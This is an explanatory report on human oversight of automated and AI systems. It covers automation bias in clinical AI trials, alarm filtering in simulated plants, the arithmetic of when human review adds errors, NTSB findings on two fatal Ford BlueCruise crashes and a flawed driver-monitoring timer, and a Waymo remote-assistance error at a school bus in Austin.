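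Overall statistics on human error don't separate these people. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 70–90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants result directly or indirectly from human error. An accident caused by a badly chosen threshold would count towards that figure, as would one caused by an operator's oversight. The review also distinguishes slips, such as pressing the wrong button, from mistakes, where people do what they intended but judged wrongly. A slip can happen whatever the AI displays, but the five failures in the table depend on the AI's output and on what the person does with it.

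| Failure | In the compressor example | Likely human root | Fact that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person follows wrong advice | The screen shows "shut down" for a healthy machine, and the operator stops it | The user, or the designer who made the advice easier to see than the evidence | The AI recommended something wrong, and the person had evidence against it |
| The person misses what the AI did not flag | The screen shows "normal" while a vibration trace on another screen climbs | The user, or the manager who assigned too many machines | The AI raised no alert, but the evidence was within reach |
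| The person overrides correct advice | The screen shows "shut down" for the failing machine, and the operator leaves it running | The user, or whoever set a threshold that produced constant false alarms | The AI was right, and the person decided against it |
| The AI filters out what the person needed | The machine's score falls just short of the threshold, and the operator has no trace to look at | Whoever set the threshold or chose what to leave off the screen | The person could not have seen the evidence in time |
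| The approval is a formality | The operator confirms every message within a second | The manager who set the workload, or the designer who asked for too many approvals | The person does not examine the case, whatever the AI's output |

The original accident was a case of missing what the AI did not flag if the operator could have opened the vibration trace, and of filtering if the operator could see only the word "normal".

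### Following wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms: people follow an automated system's output, or treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in aviation and monitoring found both forms with older, non-AI automation. The experiments with AI come largely from medicine, where researchers can give doctors a case with a known answer and plant an error in the advice.

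*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an influential 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings. For each mammogram, they also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

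| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers scored about 37 points lower when the suggestion was wrong. The study is much better evidence of how readers respond to bad advice than of how often bad advice would do harm in a clinic. The suggestions did not come from a working product, and few hospitals would knowingly buy one that was wrong 30% of the time.

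Large language models (LLMs) can present the same kind of error in fluent prose and give reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

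Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors did not affect the three sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger.

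The trial had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than no advice, or that the training was useless. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

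Bad advice can also leave a person's own mistake in place. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own flawed estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the experimenters called "false confirmation". The pathologist was already wrong, and the AI removed a chance to correct the mistake. If the pathologist had started with the right figure and abandoned it for the AI's, the AI would have introduced the error. The final reports could look identical in both cases, so only a record of the pathologist's first estimate would show which had happened.

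Time pressure weakened false confirmation, though most people would guess the opposite. Investigators therefore shouldn't assume that a heavy workload is the reason whenever a busy person accepts bad advice.

The interface designer decides when the AI's advice appears. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. A designer who puts the recommendation at the top of the page, perhaps just to save the doctor scrolling, may weaken the check the doctor is there to provide.

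Designers also determine how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction required extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. That attitude is the user's own, although an employer who promoted the tool as almost infallible may have encouraged it.

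A better interface can recover some of the loss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two additions. These were the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, derived from three LLMs of different families and shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

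The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one worked. A physician who becomes suspicious because of a red light is still relying on an automated output. The traffic light probably helps only when the other models don't make the same mistake as the first.

These results affect how much to blame a user who followed bad advice. The case against the user is strong if the contrary evidence was visible and quick to check, and colleagues shown the same information usually caught such errors. It is much weaker if skilled colleagues usually missed them too. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time, so one such error would be poor evidence that a radiologist was careless.

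### Missing alerts and missing information

When an AI raises no alert, the user has nothing to disagree with and would have to decide, unprompted, to look at something else. Whether failing to look was the user's error depends on whether they had something to look at and time to look. An operator with one compressor and its trace at eye level missed something. But if the operator had forty compressors and could open only one trace at a time, they had little chance of looking at the right one, and the root cause more likely lies with the manager who set that workload.

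If no trace was available, the cause lies further back, often with the alert threshold. Suppose the AI scores each of the forty machines once an hour, which makes 960 scores a day. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the scores from healthy machines gives the operator about 48 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold until it wrongly flags only 0.5% cuts that to about five, but the operator will no longer see a real fault that scores between the old threshold and the new one. Whoever raised the threshold may have had a good reason, because an operator could easily overlook one real alarm among 48 false ones. The error, if there was one, was not checking which real faults the change would hide.

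An experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant shows why people filter alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. They divided the volunteers into four groups. The first had no alarm filtering, the second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, and the third had the filtering plus on-screen procedures. The fourth had the filtering, the procedures and an AI that detected faults early, described the possible consequences and listed recovery steps adapted to the state of the plant.

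Every participant faced three faults. Two involved the pressure in a storage tank and produced few alarms. The third was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Filtering the alarms made little difference during the tank faults. During the flood, significantly fewer people in the filtering group let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than in the group without filtering (p = 0.034). This suggests that removing information helped when there was too much of it, but the evidence isn't strong. The researchers ran about 30 statistical tests on those two groups, and chance alone could produce one or two results below 0.05. The filter also didn't use AI.

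The AI helped with the easier faults. Compared with the group that had everything except the AI, people who used it reacted faster to both tank faults, recovered faster and performed better overall. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. The proportion who failed to control the plant did not differ significantly for any of the three faults. With 21 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives no reason to think the AI would help an overloaded operator keep control of the plant.

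Other simulations have been more encouraging. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 32 graduate students in which a decision-support system for nuclear plants cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

Their own experiment, in the same formaldehyde simulator with 47 participants, suggests how an operator might miss what the AI does not flag. During critical alarms, people with AI support looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the written procedures. They worked faster and reported a lower workload, but scored lower on questionnaires about situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing and would do next. These lower scores appear in the paper's results section, although its abstract reports that awareness increased. Overall performance was better without the AI, while the final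 consequences were about the same.

The two formaldehyde papers share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also differ on overall performance, perhaps because Abbas and colleagues averaged the three faults together. In both experiments the AI detected the faults and gave sound advice, so neither can show how often a control-room operator misses a fault when the AI gives no warning. Lower awareness is only a reason to expect that operators would miss more of them.

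### Overriding correct advice

People reject a good deal of correct advice from machines, although experiments on automation bias can give the impression that they accept whatever a machine recommends. In the mammography study, readers at every level of experience misrated 18% to 20% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a tool that performs well on its own. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources.

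This could happen in at least two ways. Some doctors may have read a correct diagnosis and rejected it, which is an override. Others may have asked questions that didn't draw out the model's best answer, so they never saw the correct advice. In the second case, part of the responsibility lies with whoever introduced the tool without showing doctors how to use it. A log of the questions and answers would show which had occurred.

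In the simulated plant, Abbas and colleagues found that people whose control settings were further from the AI's suggested values took longer to stabilise the process. The researchers treated the suggestions as optimal for the experiment. The result is a correlation, and a participant who was already confused might both set the wrong value and recover slowly.

An override that turns out badly may still have been reasonable, depending on the AI's record. Suppose a compressor's screen showed "shut down" twenty times in a month and the first nineteen were false alarms. An operator who ignores the twentieth makes an error, but one that many careful operators would make and that the person who set the threshold could have predicted. If nineteen of the twenty warnings had been genuine and the operator ignored the last one to protect the day's production figures, the human root would be the operator's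 decision, not the threshold, and the production target might be a latent root behind it.

### Approval as a formality

Organisations often require human approval because they expect the reviewer to catch the AI's errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, points out that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Some reviewers show automation bias, meaning they consider the case but give the AI too much weight. Approval can also be nominal, when the reviewer signs off without considering the case and the output is the same as it would have been without them.

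Workload can force a reviewer to approve decisions without checking them. Suppose a caseworker has to approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour shift, and reading a file properly takes six minutes. The caseworker can read at most 80 files, or 20%, and only by approving the other 320 instantly. Even if they catch every error in the files they read, they will catch only about 20% of all errors, unless they can tell which files to read without opening them. The manager who set the quota created this limit, and more training in spotting errors can't raise it.

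Investigators therefore need to compare how long the reviewer had for each case with how long a real check takes. Approval times that barely vary between simple and complicated cases also suggest that the reviewer wasn't really checking. A bare statement that staff were involved, like the one Michigan's unemployment agency gave for some of its fraud findings, doesn't show how long anyone spent on a case.

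A reviewer may also have enough time but no practical power to refuse. If rejecting a decision requires a written justification and a supervisor's consent, while approving takes one click, the designer of that process has made approval the easy choice. The experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data suggests that even a little extra effort could affect the reviewer's choice.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully a reviewer checks an AI's outputs. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its outputs, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

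The same difficulty applies to coding agents that ask permission before they run a command. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user will approve most of them. Only the user's responses to dangerous requests show whether they are checking. If the agent asks in the same way before listing files and before deleting a database, its designer has made it easy to approve both by habit. If it asked only before destructive steps, the user would have fewer requests to read and more reason to read each one.

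### When review stops reducing error

Even a reviewer who takes the job seriously can increase the total number of errors. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors leaves 70. If the reviewer also overrides 0.5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds about 50 errors. The total is then about 120, which is 20 more than with no review.

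Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $v$ the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that every caught error becomes a correct decision. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if

$$ce > v(1-e)$$

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches 30% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides less than about 0.3% of the correct outputs, or 30 cases in 9,900. The next table keeps the reviewer's 30% catch rate and 0.5% wrongful override rate and changes the AI.

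| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 without review | Errors with review | Share of errors a reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | About 398 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100 | About 120 | 49.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | About 57 | Impossible |

The reviewer who was useful with the worst AI does harm with the better ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, even a reviewer who caught all ten errors would introduce about 50 new ones. A manager who keeps the same review procedure after the AI improves greatly can make the results worse, even if front-line staff work exactly as before.

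The manager would also have trouble noticing. In the 1% example, the reviewer overrides the AI about 80 times, which looks like active oversight, but only 30 of those overrides are right. To find that out, someone has to independently check the overrides and a sample of the approvals.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the mammography study, if its published percentages hold for the set of 40 mammograms in which some suggestions were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 12 errors. Inexperienced readers would have made about 15 on average, roughly ten by failing to correct wrong suggestions and between five and six by departing from correct ones. Moderately experienced readers would have made about 14. Very experienced readers would have made about 11.5, so only they would have improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. But the researchers chose the number of wrong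 suggestions, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and are not a basis for judging radiologists.

In other settings, checking does help. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical LLM. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. An error rate that high leaves plenty for a reviewer to correct. However, the 6.5% is based on what cardiologists reported, so it may leave out errors that nobody noticed.

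People can also add something that the AI lacks. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial in which students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. The students can't simply have copied the model, since that would have given them the same score as the model. The benefit may depend on who uses the tool. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that LLM suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains.

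Some doctors expect the benefit of human review to disappear as AI improves. According to a JAMA essay reported in Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also does better than the two together. The break-even calculation shows how this could happen, but doesn't make it inevitable. Reviewers who override the AI only when they have evidence it never received, such as something the patient said during the examination, could make few enough wrongful overrides to remain useful.

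Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. In the 1% example, the reviewer prevents 30 errors and adds about 50, so review still reduces total harm if an AI error does more than about 1.65 times as much damage as a wrongful override. Stopping a healthy compressor might lose a few hours of production, while leaving a failing one running could destroy it. A plant could reasonably let the operator stop the machine when the screen shows "normal", but require a second opinion before they keep it running against a "shut down" warning.

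## When AI acts and a human supervises or helps remotely

Suppose the compressor plant tries a third arrangement, version C, in which the AI runs the machine without asking anyone while an operator sits nearby with the vibration trace and a stop button. This human-on-the-loop arrangement seems to combine version A's speed with version B's human check, but the operator has to notice, unprompted, the one hour in several thousand when the machine needs stopping.

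The software calls a remote helper when it can't resolve something. The helper answers from what they can see on a screen, then takes the next call. They have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene quickly, whereas a supervisor's main difficulty is staying attentive through long periods when nothing happens.

### How supervision degrades

Much of the recent evidence comes from cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed but leave the driver to watch the road and take over when the system misses something. SAE International, an engineering body whose definitions the industry uses, calls this Level 2. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes and reviews the research. It cites a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues, in which drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel triggered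 a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph.

Better automation can make supervision worse. In another 2025 study, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activities with a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. In a 2024 study of owners of three makes of car, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the make, although all three offered only partial automation.

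Drivers have little chance to learn from experience that looking away is risky. Suppose a system misses a serious hazard once in 100,000 miles, and a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year with it looks away 10% of the time. The driver will meet a missed hazard about once a decade, and will be looking away when it happens about once a century. Among a million such drivers, this will happen about 10,000 times a year. Each driver can conclude from a spotless record that looking away is safe, but the manufacturer could see that it isn't if it finds out about the crashes.

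The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 article on industrial control, "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. More reliable automation also gives operators less practice at controlling the plant by hand, so they lose the skill they will need in an emergency.

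People are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even if they are looking. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers reached 80% accuracy after seeing a scene for less than half a second. When Kosovicheva and colleagues put hazards in only 1% of scenes in a 2022 experiment, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Nobody in these experiments was driving, but supervising reliable automation is much more like the second experiment, because problems are rare.

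A supervisor who does notice the hazard still needs time to act. If a driver approaches a stationary vehicle at speed $v$, takes $r$ seconds to respond and then brakes with deceleration $a$, they must notice it at least

$$t = r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before they would reach it. A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens gives an idea of $r$. Drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and those who had looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5. These drivers were controlling the car themselves, so the figures may be optimistic for someone who has to take over from automation. With a two-second response and braking at 1 g, a very hard stop on a dry road, a driver at 75 mph needs about 3.7 seconds. Some drivers in a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues failed at yet another stage, because they saw the hazard and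 expected the car to deal with it.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's partial driving automation, BlueCruise, lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on mapped highways at up to 80 mph, while a camera on the steering column tracks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people.

| | San Antonio, February 24, 2024 | Philadelphia, March 3, 2024 |
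|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Longest possible view of the stopped vehicle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, according to the car | Mostly on the centre screen | On the windshield throughout |
| Braking or evasive steering by the driver | None | None |
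| Braking or evasive steering by the car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Ford did not expect the cars to stop by themselves in these conditions. It had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for stationary vehicles, because the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and the sudden braking could endanger traffic behind. The cars also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told NTSB that it did not expect this generation of sensors to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and highway speed.

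That left the driver as almost the only defence. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. A driver who had read it all could still believe that a car that slowed for traffic all day would also slow for a stopped car.

The Ford driver in San Antonio, a 44-year-old man, was heading home to Houston and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10, probably with at least some of its lights on. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped. Another motorist, who thought she was doing 65 to 70 mph, changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The Ford hit it between 5 and 15 seconds later,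 by her estimates.

The road was straight and lit. By the calculation above, the Ford driver had to notice the Honda about 3.7 seconds before impact to stop in time, and he could have seen it for about 12. His car had alerted him twice to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. (One passage in the report gives the three glances at the road a total of 0.4 seconds, but the separate durations add up to one second.)

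The first of those glances at the road began about 3.6 seconds before impact. If he had taken two seconds to respond and then braked hard, the car would not quite have stopped in time, but he could still have slowed it or changed lanes. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Eight days later, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra stopped behind it to help. A third motorist swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. Then the Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

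The 23-year-old Ford driver had been drinking. NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the sample had no documented collection time, which limits what investigators can infer from it about her state. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

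She was also driving 27 mph over the limit. At her speed, the road layout would have let her see the Elantra for about 5 seconds. By the same calculation as before, she needed at least about 3.6 seconds, which left a margin of just over a second. At 45 mph she would have had 7.9 seconds and needed about 3, a margin of nearly 5. Her actual margin may have been smaller, because the motorist who swerved might have blocked her view. The car's module recorded only the last two seconds before the crash, too little for NTSB to work out when that motorist had changed lanes.

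The Ford's sensors first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact. The software gave the detection a confidence score of zero, and emergency braking requires a score of five. It requested a collision warning within the final 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

### A timer that a glance could reset

Ford's engineers knew that drivers might stop watching the road, so the car had a camera pointed at the driver. Their software defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, and then issued an alert. If the driver ignored a series of alerts, the car would brake. But if the system detected the driver looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds, the five-second count restarted.

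A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2, and repeat this for an entire journey without an alert. Their eyes would be on the road 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 530 feet between glances. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for about 20% of the last five seconds, and the software classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

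In Philadelphia, the timer played no part in the last five seconds because the software had classed the driver as watching the road throughout. The NTSB later confirmed, using a similar car, that the software classed a person looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel as looking through the windshield. The camera measured the direction of the driver's gaze but could not detect that a phone was in the way.

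Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already had stricter rules. It gives its top ratings only to cars whose eye-tracking meets several requirements. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must also warn the driver when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and restart that count only after the driver has looked at the road for two full seconds. It must detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

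These rules might not have saved the Honda driver in San Antonio. None of the Ford driver's last three looks at the screen exceeded 1.6 seconds, so the three-second limit would have made no difference in the final five seconds. The cumulative rule is more likely to have helped, because the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But he had already received two alerts and was looking at the screen again soon after the second, so a third would have helped only if he had responded differently.

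A design that keeps the driver involved may work better than one that responds only after attention lapses. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs and colleagues in which cars that shared the steering with the driver held the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. Shared steering helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so a manufacturer would have to give up the hands-free feature it advertises.

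### The drivers, Ford and the regulators

The NTSB gives each crash a probable cause, its formal finding on why the crash happened, followed by contributing factors. Both probable causes begin with "the driver's failure to respond".

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given for that failure | Distraction, likely by the navigation screen, stemming from overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving | Alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
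| Contributing factors | The inability of the car's automation to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position, perhaps because its driver was impaired | Driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford's inadequate integration of its speed management with BlueCruise |

The six new recommendations are addressed to organisations. Ford should make the monitoring software count repeated short glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and alert drivers sooner. Ford should also require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is on, and cap how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system. NHTSA should impose similar monitoring standards on all manufacturers, and require cars to record what their automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The Department of Transportation should write its first guidelines for partial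 automation.

NTSB can find that a driver caused a crash and ask Ford to prevent the next one without contradicting itself. Nobody can correct what the San Antonio driver did in the last five seconds before the crash, but Ford can change the timer in every new car it builds. NTSB could have recommended more driver education instead, but it considered instructions and warnings to be of limited use and had found the San Antonio driver familiar with the car and its automation.

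NTSB found that Ford's timer "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction", but did not include the timer in the probable cause or contributing factors for either crash. That may be defensible, since it is uncertain whether a better timer would have prevented either one. But someone who reads only the causal statement for San Antonio will learn that the automation was unable to detect the Honda, and not that people had decided that the cruise control should ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph and that a fifth of a second counted as attention.

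The drivers' conduct still matters. The man in San Antonio was sober, knew the system, had received two alerts and had a clear view of a hazard that another motorist had just avoided. He chose to keep reading the screen. The case against the driver in Philadelphia is much stronger, because drinking before driving would have been dangerous even in a car with no automation, and she also chose her speed.

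One design change might have helped in Philadelphia despite her condition. The Ford had an optional feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. She was probably not using it, because it allows at most 20 mph over the limit and she was going faster than that. If Ford had made the feature compulsory in hands-free mode, with no allowance over the limit, the car would have approached at about 45 mph, assuming it read the work-zone signs correctly. With the full allowance, it could still have been going 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that at the lower speed, the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert her sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

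Partial automation may not make roads safer overall. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking, and found no lower crash rate among the partially automated cars. The cars were Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems. If it does, manufacturers are asking drivers to supervise the system, a job people do badly, and offering them convenience but no added safety in return.

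Manufacturers may also not hear about these failures, which makes it harder to learn from them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB after a month. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford sent NHTSA 35 reports of crashes involving partial automation, while Tesla sent 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. Tesla's cars report most such crashes automatically, so the gap suggests that other manufacturers are missing many crashes, not that their cars are safer.

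### A school bus in Austin

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. Waymo employs people to respond in this way to requests from its driverless taxis, which have nobody on board who could take over. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a remote worker answered a request incorrectly. The agency had not determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary report in March 2026.

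At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. Because the street has no central divider, Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop too. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus.

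The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed. There was no crash.

Waymo classifies its system as SAE Level 4, which means that within certain areas or conditions it handles all of the driving and should reach a safe stop if something fails, without needing a driver to take over. The Austin event is consistent with this label, because the assistant did not steer or brake. But the label describes who does the driving, and the car can still depend on a person for a fact that determines what it does next. In Austin, the software had correctly stopped the car, which then moved off after a person gave it a false answer.

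In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this was probably a real query, one whose answer changes what the system can do. A "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. The assistant was also a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, only if the car would have stayed there without an answer, and that isn't clear from the preliminary account.

### The question, the view and the fallback

The remote assistant's wrong answer is the obvious human cause. At least three earlier decisions by other people at Waymo could have made that answer more likely or more harmful.

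One problem was the wording. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "No" could mean that it isn't a school bus, that its lights are off, or that the assistant couldn't see any lights, and the car's software can't distinguish between these. Two separate questions with a "can't tell" option would have let an uncertain assistant say so.

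The assistant's view of the scene may also have contributed. Waymo's engineers decided which camera feeds the assistant could see, at what quality and for how long. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still image or interrupted video could make active signals look inactive, though the extended stop arms should have been visible in either. Four human drivers had just passed the bus, which the assistant might have taken as a sign that the road was open. The preliminary account confirms none of these possibilities, so investigators still need to test them.

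Engineers also had to decide how much a single answer should count. In an invented example, the car's software is 90% confident that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

or about one in six. If the software had started at 50%, the figure would be one in fifty. Waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus costs a passenger a minute or two, while passing an active one could kill a child, so either risk seems too high. The designer could have made the car ask a second assistant whenever the first one contradicted its own sensors.

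Waiting isn't always safe. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars that stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Pressure to keep roads clear gives a company a reason to let its cars move on quickly once a remote helper answers. Koopman suspected that similar pressure explained Cruise's pull-over. The fallback needs to depend on the situation, since a car waiting for a school bus is doing what the law requires of all traffic.

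Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles, and according to a survey cited by School Bus Fleet, drivers illegally pass school buses about 39.3 million times in a year. That is a reason to want driverless cars that reliably stop, and this one had stopped and waited until it received the answer.

### The recall and the later incidents

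The January event on East Oltorf Street was part of a longer series. NHTSA had opened an evaluation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses on October 17, 2025. Waymo says it finished installing new software on the affected cars by mid-November, and on December 10 it formally notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The East Oltorf Street event came about two months after the fix. NTSB is also looking at a January 14 event involving a bus on a special-needs route.

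On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The report gives 19 documented violations in Austin, fewer than the 23 in Blad's article, perhaps because the counts come from different dates. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

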